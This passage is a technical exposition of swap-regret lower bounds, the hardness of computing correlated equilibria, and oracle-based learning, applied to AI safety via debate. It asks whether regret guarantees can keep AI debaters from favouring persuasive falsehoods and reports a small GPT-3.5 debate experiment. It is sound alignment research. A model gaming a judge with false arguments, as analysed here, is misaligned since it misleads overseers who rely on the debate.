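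The regret per round is small. Moving one level down the path raises the chance of a reward by only $2/((D+1)(D+2))$, which is about 0.004 for a run of a million rounds. But doubling the number of rounds adds only one level to the tree, so this difference shrinks with a power of $\log T$ rather than a power of $T$. Swap regret can fall below $\varepsilon$ only once $\log T$ exceeds some power of $1/\varepsilon$, so $T$ must be exponential in that power.

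### How many rounds the bounds require

The tree needs nearly $4T$ actions. If the number of actions $N$ is smaller, the adversary uses a tree with $N/4$ leaves and stays on each path for $4T/N$ rounds. Each leaf has a twin, and a new coin toss in every round decides which of the two can give a reward. Over 100 rounds, a learner picks the right twin at most 50 times on average, but the better twin is right about 54 times. This excess grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Summed over all the leaves, it gives an average swap regret of about $\sqrt{N/T}$, so the learner needs about $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

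A learner therefore needs either about $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds or exponentially many in a power of $1/\varepsilon$, whichever is smaller. If $\mathcal{M}(N,\varepsilon)$ is the number of rounds that the best algorithm needs, Dagan and colleagues' results combine, up to constant factors, into

$$\min\left\{\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2} + 2^{\Omega(\varepsilon^{-1/3})},\ \frac{N}{\varepsilon^2\log^{10}N}\right\} \;\le\; \mathcal{M}(N,\varepsilon) \;\le\; \min\left\{\left(\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{O(1/\varepsilon)},\ \frac{N\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

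Here $\Omega(\cdot)$ means at least some constant times the expression in brackets. The second terms on the two sides differ only by powers of $\log N$, so Blum and Mansour's method is close to optimal when there are few enough actions. The first terms have very different exponents, $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The exponent $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ comes from a separate construction with an adaptive adversary. The tree gives only $\varepsilon^{-1/6}$, or $\varepsilon^{-1/5}$ if the rewards in one round may add up to more than 1.

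Peng and Rubinstein have a stronger bound. They prove that an adversary that fixes its rewards in advance can force a total swap regret of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{T}{\log T},\ \sqrt{N^{1-o(1)}\,T}\right\}.$$

With enough actions, the first term applies, so the average swap regret is at least of order $1/\log T$. The learner then needs $2^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds to bring that average down to $\varepsilon$.

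| Result | Adversary | Rounds when actions are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Dagan and colleagues, tree | Fixed in advance | at least $2^{\Omega(\varepsilon^{-1/6})}$ |
| Dagan and colleagues, second construction | Adaptive | at least $2^{\Omega(\varepsilon^{-1/3})}$ |
| Peng and Rubinstein | Fixed in advance | at least $2^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| TreeSwap | Adaptive | at most $(\log N/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ |

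So $1/\varepsilon$ is the right exponent, up to a constant. The base remains open, since it includes $\log N$ in the upper bound but not in the lower one.

The constant in the exponent matters a great deal in practice, and the theorem as stated doesn't specify it. If the minimum number of rounds is $e^{c/\varepsilon}$, then two plausible values of $c$ give very different pictures:

| Swap regret | Minimum rounds if $c=1$ | Minimum rounds if $c=0.1$ |
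|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $5\times10^{8}$ | 7 |
| 0.01 | $3\times10^{43}$ | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | $2\times10^{434}$ | $3\times10^{43}$ |

A judge margin of 0.1 and a limit of 1% on falsehoods required a swap regret of 0.001, which is impractical in both columns. With $c=0.01$, however, the minimum would be only 22,000 rounds. The theorem establishes that the number of rounds needed grows extremely fast beyond some level of accuracy, but not what that level is.

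It also concerns the worst environment. In the tree, the best replacement for an action depends on coin tosses at every time scale, from half the run down to a couple of rounds. A debater with a stable judge and a stable mix of questions may need far fewer rounds, though this isn't guaranteed in advance.

### Scoring the actions that were drawn

These bounds apply to regret measured on the learner's distribution. For regret measured on the drawn actions, Blum and Mansour had already proved a much stronger lower bound. An adaptive adversary can force a total swap regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$, so the learner needs about $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for any accuracy $\varepsilon$. With $2^{300}$ arguments, that is more than $10^{90}$ rounds even for an average swap regret of 0.5.

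The difference comes from chance, as in the earlier example with a billion actions. A learner that divides its play evenly among $N$ actions uses each one in only about $T/N$ rounds, and some other action will have done better in those rounds by an amount of order $\sqrt{T/N}$. Over $N$ actions this adds up to $\sqrt{NT}$. A learner could avoid the problem by concentrating on a few actions, but an adaptive adversary can stop rewarding any action that the learner uses too often.

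This rules out a no-swap-regret guarantee for the texts a debater actually wrote, but it weakens the bound on falsehoods less. That bound needs only one swap function, which replaces each falsehood with its true counterpart and doesn't depend on the draws. If the policy's probabilities imply that 1% of its arguments are false, the share in a million actual debates will typically be within about 0.01 percentage points of that. Low swap regret on the distribution therefore still limits the number of false arguments in the transcripts.

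### Structured games

Swap regret can be hard to reduce even when a game's rewards are simpler than an arbitrary list. In the tree construction, only one action wins in each round, so the rewards have a Littlestone dimension of 1, however many actions there are. External regret is easy to reduce in this setting, but swap regret still requires exponentially many rounds.

Extensive-form games impose a different kind of structure, because two plans that differ only in rarely reached situations earn nearly the same reward. In 2024, Constantinos Daskalakis, Gabriele Farina and colleagues showed that this isn't enough either. For a game tree with $m$ nodes, an adversary that fixes its play in advance can force any learner to take at least

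$$\exp\Bigl(\Omega\bigl(\min\{m^{1/14},\ \varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

rounds. No learner can therefore reach a swap regret of $\varepsilon$ in a number of rounds that is polynomial in both $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues extended the lower bounds to general convex sets, where an action is a point and a swap function may send any point to any other. If the set has $d$ dimensions, reaching a swap regret of $1/\text{poly}(d)$ takes a number of rounds exponential in $d$. With convex losses on a line, where $d=1$, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds were enough, so the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. Learners can avoid these bounds by competing with a smaller set of swap functions, but the guarantee is weaker.

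### Computing an equilibrium without learning it

A lower bound on learning doesn't rule out other ways of finding a correlated equilibrium. A learner discovers the rewards round by round, and an adversary can choose them to keep the learner's regret high. A developer who knows the whole game could instead try to calculate the equilibrium directly.

Linear programming works very well for small games. In a two-player game with $N$ actions each, a correlated equilibrium is a solution to a linear program with $N^2$ unknown probabilities and $2N(N-1)$ constraints, one for each way a player might replace one action with another. Standard methods solve it exactly in polynomial time, so high accuracy takes little computation. In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden extended this result to many-player games with compact descriptions, if each player has only a modest number of actions.

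The method requires all the rewards in one place. Peng and Rubinstein cite a 2018 result that two players who each know only their own rewards must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to $N$ to reach an accuracy of $1/\text{poly}(N)$. At any fixed accuracy, a power of $\log N$ bits is enough.

The harder case is a game with a short description and an enormous number of strategies, whose complexity Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left open. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (October 2026) that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in such a game can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

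Their result uses the complexity class PPAD, which contains search problems for which a certain kind of argument, related to fixed-point theorems, guarantees a solution without giving a fast way to find one. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so finding a correlated equilibrium can't be harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, but surprisingly it isn't always easier.

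### Fixed sets

A fixed point of a function $f$ is a point that $f$ leaves in place. A fixed set is a finite set $S$ in which every point is a weighted average of the points that $f$ produces from $S$:

$$S \subseteq \operatorname{conv} f(S).$$

A fixed point is a fixed set with one member, and a cycle is a fixed set in which each point is the image of another. Some fixed sets are neither. Let $f$ double each number's distance from 1/2, stopping at 0 and 1. Then $f$ moves 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.7. Both 0.4 and 0.6 lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so together they form a fixed set, although neither is a fixed point.

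An imitation game connects fixed sets to correlated equilibria. Two players choose points $x$ and $y$ in the cube $[0,1]^d$, with payoffs

$$u_1(x,y) = -\lVert x-y\rVert^2, \qquad u_2(x,y) = -\lVert y-f(x)\rVert^2.$$

Player 1 wants to be close to $y$, and player 2 wants to be close to $f(x)$. When a player is uncertain about the target, the target's average minimizes the expected squared distance. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended $x$ must therefore be the average of the $y$'s that the mediator might have recommended with it, and each $y$ must be the average of the corresponding values of $f(x)$. So every recommended $x$ is an average of values of $f$ at recommended points, and the recommended $x$'s form a fixed set. If the equilibrium is $\varepsilon$-approximate, the error in the fixed set is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

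It remains to show that fixed sets are hard to find, which Anagnostides and colleagues do by recovering a nearly fixed point from any small fixed set. Cycles are the easier case. Replace $f$ with a slower function that moves each point only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way:

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha f(x).$$

This function has the same fixed points as $f$. A cycle of $k$ points under $f_\alpha$ takes steps of length at most $\alpha$, so all its points lie within $k\alpha$ of one another. The steps add up to zero because the cycle returns to its start. If $f$ maps nearby points to nearby points, the steps are also nearly equal, so each must be small compared with $\alpha$. Every point in the cycle is then nearly a fixed point of $f$. For instance, if $f$ never increases distances and $\alpha = 0.0001$, then $f$ moves each point in a 100-point cycle by at most 0.02.

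In a general fixed set, the points could stay far apart even when the steps are tiny, because each point is an average of several images. The proof therefore combines many copies of $f$, each with its own speed set by $\alpha$, into one function on a higher-dimensional space. A fixed set of the combined function must use the same averaging weights at every speed. Those weights define a random walk on the $k$ points. The walk spreads out further over longer time scales, but its entropy can't exceed $\log k$, so with enough copies there is a speed at which it hardly spreads any further. At that speed, the points that the walk reaches lie close together, and at least one of them is nearly a fixed point. TreeSwap's proof also relies on the fact that a bounded quantity can't grow by much at every level.

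The researchers had worked on the problem for most of a year and had a proof for fixed sets of constant size in low dimensions. They gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which produced the argument that uses several speeds. The researchers then simplified that argument.

### The conditions on support and precision

The support of an equilibrium is the set of strategy profiles that it gives positive probability. An algorithm that lists its answer in polynomial time can list only polynomially many profiles, and the theorems depend on how the number of profiles compares with the accuracy. In the table, $C$ is any fixed number of at least 1, and $c$ is a positive constant that may depend on $C$. $B$ is the number of bits needed to describe the game.

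| Game | Profiles allowed | Accuracy $\varepsilon$ at which the problem is PPAD-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Two players choose points in $[0,1]^d$, and each payoff is concave and quadratic in the player's own point | $d^C$ | $d^{-c}$ |
| A constant number of players choose points in polytopes, with multilinear payoffs | $B^C$ | $2^{-\text{poly}(B)}$ |
| The same polytope games, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true | $B^C$ | $B^{-c}$ |

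A polytope is a region with flat sides, described here by a list of linear inequalities. Multilinear payoffs are linear in each player's strategy when the others' strategies are held fixed.

Anagnostides and colleagues point out that an approximate fixed set is easy to find if it may contain many points. One can start at any point, apply $f$ about $1/\varepsilon$ times, and give all the visited points equal weight. Each point except the first is the image of the one before, so the error is of order $\varepsilon$. The hardness result applies only when the allowed number of points is too small for this construction.

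Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, the theorems therefore rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy, as it does for linear programs. They don't rule out one whose running time and output size grow polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$. Such an algorithm would greatly improve on TreeSwap, where $1/\varepsilon$ appears in the exponent. The lower bounds on learning imply that it couldn't work just by having no-swap-regret learners play against each other.

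For the two-player games in the first row, a lower bound also holds without any assumption about PPAD. An algorithm that can learn the payoffs only by querying their values at chosen points needs $2^{\Omega(d/\log d)}$ queries to find an equilibrium with the stated support and accuracy.

### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

The third row of the table rests on a 2016 conjecture by Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein about generalized circuits, which are networks of simple arithmetic and logical gates that may contain loops. The task is to assign each node a value between 0 and 1 so that every gate's output is correct for its inputs, within a small tolerance. Earlier work had shown that this task is PPAD-hard. They conjectured that it remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant share of the gates may fail.

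Allowing some gates to fail reduces the accuracy needed in the polytope games. One broken gate among $d$ barely affects the average error, so an equilibrium must be extremely accurate to guarantee that every gate works. The proof then needs a number of copies of $f$ that grows polynomially with $d$, and the required $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. If some gates may fail, a constant average error is enough, so the proof needs only about $\log d$ copies and $\varepsilon$ shrinks only polynomially in $d$.

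In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture by an unreleased internal model. The proof was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the release the next day in *Open No More* (2026), and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release that he made with Claude, lists the proof as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". The manuscripts are at different stages of verification, and Anagnostides and colleagues want human experts to check this proof before they treat the theorem as established, so they state the third row conditionally. If the proof is correct, that row will no longer depend on a conjecture.

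Hardness results for related problems also depend on the conjecture. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) assumes it for a result at constant accuracy, as does *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which studies a market-like method for allocating goods without money.

All the PPAD-hardness results still depend on the unproven assumption that PPAD problems have no fast algorithms. This assumption would be false if P = NP. Fortnow notes that none of OpenAI's October results brings us closer to resolving P versus NP.

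### Where efficient computation survives

None of this affects the schemes for constant $\varepsilon$, because the hard cases require $\varepsilon$ to shrink as the game grows. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, TreeSwap finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of an extensive-form game in polynomial time.

Extensive-form games are a special class of polytope games, so hardness for polytopes in general doesn't settle their complexity. It is still open whether some algorithm can find their correlated equilibria in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$, even with two players. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) show in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* that such an algorithm exists for finite-horizon Markov games if the number of players is fixed.

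In a Markov game, all the players see the current state and choose actions at the same time. Their choices determine the rewards and the chances of moving to each next state. A player's strategy is a complete policy that specifies what to do in every situation. As in the extensive-form equilibria above, the mediator reveals the whole recommended policy before play begins. With $S$ states, $H$ stages, $n$ players and at most $A$ actions per player in each state, the algorithm takes time

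$$S\left(\frac{AH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(n)},$$

apart from a factor polynomial in the number of bits in the description. The accuracy now appears in the base and not in the exponent.

Solving the last stage first and working backwards is the natural method, but it fails because players see their recommendations for later stages before making their first move. In an example from the paper, player 1 can stop and receive 5/4, or continue to a game where both players choose Bach or Stravinsky. Player 1 gets 2 if both choose Bach, 1 if both choose Stravinsky, and 0 if they differ. A mediator who tosses a fair coin between the two matching outcomes gives player 1 an average of 3/2, so working backwards leads to the recommendation to continue. But if the recommended policy includes Stravinsky, player 1 knows from the start that continuing is worth only 1, and does better to stop. Stopping in that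 case raises player 1's average from 3/2 to 13/8.

The remedy is to use a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium at each state, meaning a correlated equilibrium in which a player's expected payoff from obeying is the same for every recommendation. For example, always recommending Bach qualifies and makes continuing worth 2. Since a player who reads ahead can no longer infer anything about the expected payoff from the recommendation, they have no reason to avoid a state. The mediator also draws the recommendations independently across states, so a player can't use the advice for one state to predict play in another.

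To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm tries a grid of possible payoffs for each player and solves a linear program for each combination. There are about $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ combinations, which is why the number of players appears in the exponent. This approach can't be extended much further, because Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem with independent recommendations is PPAD-hard for games with many players at an accuracy of order $1/n$, and for three players at exponentially small $\varepsilon$.

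A debate with few possible moves fits this model. Suppose two debaters each pick one of three moves at the same time in each of four rounds, and both see the full record of earlier moves. There are $1 + 9 + 81 + 729 = 820$ possible records before a move, so each debater has $3^{820}$ policies, or about $10^{391}$. The algorithm's running time depends on the number of possible records, not the number of policies.

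With free text, the number of possible records is astronomical. The algorithm also needs the complete table of rewards and a central computer that plans for both sides, so debaters who train separately can't use it, and a hardness result from 2023 rules out efficient independent no-regret learning in Markov games. The method also doesn't apply if the debaters have private notes or knowledge, because the state is then no longer visible to both.

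## Can a model that finds good replies replace a search over all replies?

TreeSwap reduces the number of rounds, but Dagan and colleagues note that each round still takes time proportional to $N$ when the actions are listed. That is far too long when there are $2^{300}$ arguments.

Language models write good arguments without going through every possible text. Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, proposed building on this ability. Hazan treats the AI as a procedure that looks at everything played so far and returns the best response:

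$$\text{best response after round } t \;=\; \arg\max_i \sum_{s=1}^{t} f_s[i].$$

Such a procedure is called an optimisation oracle. Theorists assume that its answers are correct, count each call to it as one step, and study how much total work a learner then needs.

### An exact best response is not enough

The simplest way to use an oracle is to "follow the leader", playing whichever action has the highest total so far. An example in Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* shows that this can fail with only two actions. In terms of rewards, suppose the actions are two arguments, A and B, and that A earns 0.5 in round 1 while B earns 0. After that, B earns 1 in even rounds, A earns 1 in odd rounds, and the other argument earns 0. A is then half a point ahead before each even round, and B is half a point ahead before each later odd round, so from round 2 on the learner always picks the argument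 that is about to earn nothing. Playing either argument every time would have earned about $T/2$ over $T$ rounds.

Faster algorithms exist, but they are still too slow at this scale. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) give the learner an exact optimisation oracle and a second oracle that looks up any single reward. Their algorithm reaches an external regret of $\varepsilon$ in about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$ total time, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas multiplicative weights needs about $N/\varepsilon^2$. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below 1/2 in much less than $\sqrt N$ time. For $2^{300}$ arguments, $\sqrt N$ is about $10^{45}$.

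The same limit applies to two players in a zero-sum game who each have a perfect best-response oracle. Hazan and Koren construct games in which a best response only moves the player from one candidate to a slightly better one nearby. By a 1983 result of David Aldous on local search, finding the end of a long chain of such improvements takes about $\sqrt N$ steps. Hazan and Koren's own algorithm similarly picks about $\sqrt N$ actions at random, probably including one fairly late in the chain of leaders, and then tracks the roughly $\sqrt N$ leaders that remain.

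An exact oracle is much more useful in a stable environment. If the opponent's arguments are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the best response to a sample whose size is proportional to $\log N$ is also good against future draws. An exact oracle also helps more if few actions are ever the best response to past play. If there are at most $L$ such actions, Hazan and Koren get an average external regret of order $\sqrt{L\log(LT)/T}$, with little computation per round. A debater facing a fixed judge and a fixed opponent might be in one of these situations, but a debater training against a learning opponent can't count on it.

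### Adding noise before optimising

The two-argument example works because the environment can predict the leader. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader adds a random number to each action's total before picking the highest. Kalai and Vempala, in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper by James Hannan.

One choice of noise makes the method easy to analyse. For each action $i$, draw $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set $v_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, which gives $v_i$ a Gumbel distribution. If the learner picks the action with the highest value of $\eta\sum_s f_s[i] + v_i$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, then

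$$\Pr(\text{pick } i) = \frac{e^{\eta\sum_s f_s[i]}}{\sum_j e^{\eta\sum_s f_s[j]}}.$$

These are exactly the probabilities that multiplicative weights would use. The learner samples from this distribution without listing its probabilities, and each sample takes one call to an oracle that can handle the noise.

In the two-argument example with 10,000 rounds, a suitable $\eta$ is about 0.008. A lead of half a point then gives the leader a probability of only 50.1%, so the learner earns about 0.499 per round instead of 0.

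The general proof compares the real learner with a hypothetical one that adds the current round to its totals before choosing. Without noise, the hypothetical learner would have no regret. Noise adds regret of order $(\log N)/\eta$ over the whole run. The real learner must choose before seeing the current round, but one round changes its probabilities by only about $\eta$, so this adds at most about $\eta T$ more regret. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ balances the two terms and gives total external regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$.

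This doesn't contradict the $\sqrt N$ lower bound, because the oracle now has to maximize totals that include separate noise for every action. In some problems that is no harder than before. A driver choosing among routes can add noise to the travel time on each road. This amounts to adding one invented day of traffic to the records, which an exact route planner can handle. Hazan and Koren note that the method requires rewards that are linear in a small number of features like these travel times.

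No one knows a set of features like this for free text, so Chen and colleagues assume a "smooth" oracle, which adds independent noise to all $N$ totals and then returns the best response. This is a substantially stronger assumption than an exact oracle, because the lower bound implies that no efficient procedure can build a smooth oracle from an exact one in every game.

### From external regret to swap regret

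Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader uses only the totals, and Paes Leme and colleagues proved that no such method can guarantee low swap regret. TreeSwap gets around this by having each learner start afresh and update on its own schedule. Because it accepts any external-regret learner, it also works with a noisy oracle. In each round, a debater could do the following:

1. Pick one of the $d$ levels of the tree at random.
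2. Collect the opponent's play from the start of that level's active period to the end of its last finished stretch.
3. Ask the noisy oracle for the best response to this part of the record, with noise proportional to the length of a stretch.
4. Play the answer.

Gumbel noise gives the same distribution as TreeSwap with multiplicative weights, so the same swap regret bound holds. Chen and colleagues set this family of algorithms aside because its running time is polynomial in $N$, but it needs only one call per round to their own smooth oracle.

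The number of rounds remains the obstacle. By the earlier estimates for $10^{100}$ actions, a swap regret of 0.2 would take about $3\times10^{35}$ rounds and as many oracle calls. The lower bounds on rounds, including Anagnostides and colleagues' bound for high-dimensional convex sets, apply even to learners with unlimited computing power, so an oracle that answers queries about the past can't lower them.

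Chen and colleagues use far fewer rounds by aiming for low internal and external regret instead. Their learner chooses among replacement rules, of which there are $N^2$ of the form "whenever you would play $i$, play $j$" and $N$ of the form "always play $j$". In each round it does this:

1. It asks a noisy oracle which rule would have earned the most so far, and repeats this with fresh noise $m$ times.
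2. It gives each of the $m$ answers equal weight, which produces a random replacement rule.
3. It finds a distribution $x$ over arguments that this random rule leaves unchanged, and plays it.

Suppose that $m=5$ and that the oracle returns "replace A with B" twice, "replace B with C" twice and "always play A" once. The distribution that this mixture leaves unchanged is

$$x[A] = \tfrac39,\qquad x[B]=\tfrac29,\qquad x[C]=\tfrac49 .$$

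For example, applying the random rule leaves B with probability $\tfrac25\left(\tfrac39+\tfrac29\right) = \tfrac29$, as before. Every other argument has probability zero. In general, $m$ rules involve at most $2m$ arguments, so the learner can find $x$ by solving a small linear program, however large $N$ is.

As in Blum and Mansour's method, the learner gets the same reward as the random rule would have, because applying the rule leaves $x$ unchanged. Its regret against any single rule is therefore the external regret of choosing among $N^2+N$ rules. Since $\log(N^2+N)$ is about twice $\log N$, total internal and external regret are both of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$.

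The theorem sets $m$ to $T\log(T/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. If the constant in the regret bound is 1, reaching an average regret of 0.05 with $2^{300}$ arguments takes about 83,000 rounds. With $\delta = 0.01$, each round takes about 1.3 million oracle calls, or about $10^{11}$ in total. In December 2023, Hazan described the algorithm as "not yet practical".

Even so, the result does not guarantee low swap regret, as the earlier example of a debater that never repeats an argument shows.

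Chen and colleagues do bound swap regret in a special game, where $r$ arguments earn 1 whatever the opponent does and all the others earn at most a small amount $\rho$, which they write as $\varepsilon$. (The $r$ good arguments may also earn up to $\rho$ extra.) Low external regret forces the learner to play mostly good arguments. Among those, each of the $r$ replacements can gain no more than the internal regret. The total swap regret is at most about

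$$2\rho T + r\sqrt{T\log N}.$$

The new algorithm isn't necessary for this game. No argument's payoff ever exceeds $1+\rho$, and a learner with low external regret already earns almost 1 per round, so no swap function can add more than about $\rho T + \sqrt{T\log N}$ in total. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader achieves this smaller bound, which doesn't depend on $r$, with one oracle call per round.

### The debate experiment

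Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps language models debate. They ran the experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-3.5, now long out of date, as both debaters and the judge. The debaters debated 100 questions from the easy part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could see the passage. Each debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either continued the debate or voted.

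There were four conditions:

| Condition | Debaters' text | Probabilities shown to the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Always the likeliest next word | As the judge gave them |
| Reward noise | Always the likeliest next word | With random noise (standard deviation 0.2) |
| Debater sampling | Random, at temperature 0.8 | As the judge gave them |
| Combined | Random, at temperature 0.8 | With random noise (standard deviation 0.2) |

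The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy conditions than in the control. The increase was largest in the combined condition, with $p=0.045$ in a one-tailed test. That is weak evidence, since a standard correction for three comparisons would require a $p$-value below about 0.017. The judge also nearly always continued until the last round, when the prompt told it to decide.

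The experiment doesn't test swap regret. The debaters didn't learn from one debate to the next, so they had no history of play to optimise against. Calculating swap regret would also require the judge's rewards for arguments the debaters could have made but didn't. The experiment doesn't measure whether debaters choose honesty either, because their instructions forbade them to change their assigned answer. Its noise is only loosely related to the noise in the theory, which is added to each argument's total past reward before the oracle picks a winner.

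### The hidden game problem

Buzaglo and colleagues (October 2025) don't require rewards to be fixed at about 1 and 0. In every round, each action in their hidden set of $r$ good actions must earn more than any action outside it, but the order within the set can change, so swap regret matters here.

To extend its list of candidates, the learner queries an oracle about each one to find the action that would have done best in the rounds where it played that candidate. The answer always belongs to the hidden set, and if it isn't on the list yet, the learner adds it and restarts.

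On a stretch of $\ell$ rounds between additions, with at most $r$ candidates, Blum and Mansour's method has a total swap regret of order $r\sqrt{\ell\log r}$. There are at most about $r$ stretches, and the sum is largest when they are equally long, which gives the earlier bound:

$$r\sqrt{rT\log r} = \sqrt{T r^3\log r}.$$

This reasoning requires that, within each stretch, no argument outside the list would have been a better replacement for a candidate. A learner that keeps checking meets this condition because it adds any better replacement as soon as one appears.

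The main algorithm stops checking and adds candidates only during the first $\log T$ rounds, or about 20 rounds in a run of a million. The list can at most double each time, so this limit keeps it manageable even in games without a hidden set. To protect the learner in such games, the algorithm also runs Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader over all $N$ actions, and a third algorithm sets the weight on each part.

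The published proof doesn't cover an opponent who later makes an undiscovered action the best one. Its key inequality applies to every stretch except the last, and the last stretch contains nearly all the rounds. The following example shows that the gap matters. The hidden set is A, B, C and D, and everything else always earns 0. During the first $\log T$ rounds, A earns 1 and the other three earn 0.2, so A is the only one of the four that is sure to join the list. The rest of the run goes like this:

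| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | B |
| Second third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | B |
| Last third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | C |

As in the earlier game with three stretches, the opponent makes the second stretch slightly longer so that C stays ahead throughout the last one. The list earns at most 0.2 per round, so the learner relies almost entirely on the perturbed leader. The learner averages about 0.47 per round, the same as always playing B, C or D, and its external regret is close to zero. But nearly every time it plays C, D is best. Replacing C with D would gain 0.8 per round in a third of the rounds, so its swap regret is about 0.27. According to the theorem with $r=4$, this swap regret should vanish as $T$ grows.

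The bound holds for a learner that uses only the list and keeps checking it throughout the run, but the proof doesn't show that one algorithm can achieve the bound and also keep external regret low in games without a hidden set. Buzaglo was still presenting the work in February 2026, as a first step towards an algorithmic framework for alignment, according to Caltech's *CAIA Speaker Event* (2026).

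### Would the hidden set contain the honest arguments?

The hidden set depends only on the judge's rewards, and some simple debates don't have one. In the example with easy and hard questions, the short argument earns the most on easy questions and the least on hard ones. A set without the short argument fails on easy questions, so a hidden set must include it. The set must then also include the other two arguments, because both earn more on hard questions. Only the set of all three arguments, including the false one, therefore satisfies the assumption.

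The assumption is more plausible when the debaters face the same question repeatedly, because most texts are irrelevant to any given question and a sensible judge would reward them less than relevant ones. But the hidden set would then consist of relevant arguments, which can be true or false. If the set contains a particular truth, it must also contain any persuasive falsehood that sometimes earns more than that truth. The debater's honesty then depends on the rewards within the set, where the judge margin matters as much as before.

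If every truth earned more than every falsehood in every round, the hidden set could contain exactly the truths. The falsehoods would then be dominated actions, which mean-based learners rarely play anyway. So the assumption guarantees honesty only when ensuring low swap regret adds little.

### Does a language model qualify as an oracle?

A language model usually gives a good answer, but the definition requires the best one. *Paper 1 Quiz* (2008), from a machine learning course, gives an example in which small errors lead to very large losses. Suppose there are 99 arguments and 100 equal stretches of rounds. Every argument loses throughout the first stretch, and in each later stretch exactly one argument loses, a different one each time. Suppose also that an oracle always returns the argument about to lose. That argument's past losses are at most twice those of the best argument, and the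 difference never exceeds 1% of the rounds in the run. Yet a learner that follows this oracle loses every round, while any fixed argument would have lost only 2% of them.

A language model is unlikely to make such perfectly timed errors by accident. But an opponent that knows which arguments the model tends to overrate could time its play to exploit this, so answers that are good on average aren't enough for a guarantee.

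The model can replace the search if its distribution over texts is close enough to the one the algorithm calls for. Hazan allows for this kind of approximation. If the two distributions differ by at most $\kappa$ in the probability of any set of texts, the learner's average reward differs by at most $\kappa$ and its swap regret by at most $2\kappa$. A target of 0.001 for swap regret would then require $\kappa$ to be below 0.0005. With $2^{300}$ texts, no one can check this by comparing individual probabilities.

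The prescribed distribution is also strange for a language model to imitate, since every text gets independent noise, even meaningless strings. Suppose one argument always earns 1 and every other text earns 0. With $2^{300}$ texts and a run of 83,000 rounds, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader would output mostly random strings for the first 4,200 rounds, because there are so many of them.

A language model would start from sensible text instead. In multiplicative weights, starting from such a distribution replaces $\log N$ in the regret bound with $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the starting probability of the argument the learner is compared with. This helps a great deal if $p$ is $10^{-20}$ rather than $2^{-300}$. But the guarantee is weaker for arguments the model is unlikely to write, and there is none for arguments it would never write. If the best honest argument is one of these, the debater can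 meet the guarantee for the others without finding it.

The oracle also requires the score that each untried argument would have received against everything the opponent has argued. A human judge can't score all these alternatives, so the model would have to predict the judge's reactions, and any mistakes in its predictions would become errors in the oracle.

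## Are guarantees against fewer kinds of remapping affordable?

Swap regret compares a learner with all $N^N$ rules for replacing its $N$ actions, and few of those rules relate to honesty. A learner that competes with only a smaller set $\Phi$ of rules can need far fewer rounds. How many fewer depends on how rich $\Phi$ is, and the guarantee is useful only if $\Phi$ contains the rules that matter for honesty.

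### Learning over rules instead of actions

The standard method is a recipe that Geoffrey Gordon, Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks published in 2008. It treats the rules in $\Phi$ as if they were actions. Each round goes like this:

1. An algorithm with low external regret picks a mixture $\phi_t$ of rules.
2. The learner finds a distribution $x_t$ that the mixture leaves unchanged, so that $\phi_t(x_t) = x_t$, and plays it.
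3. The learner sees the rewards $f_t$ and credits each rule $\phi$ with what $\phi(x_t)$ would have earned.

Write $\langle x, f\rangle$ for the average reward of a distribution $x$. Since $x_t = \phi_t(x_t)$, the regret against any rule $\phi$ is

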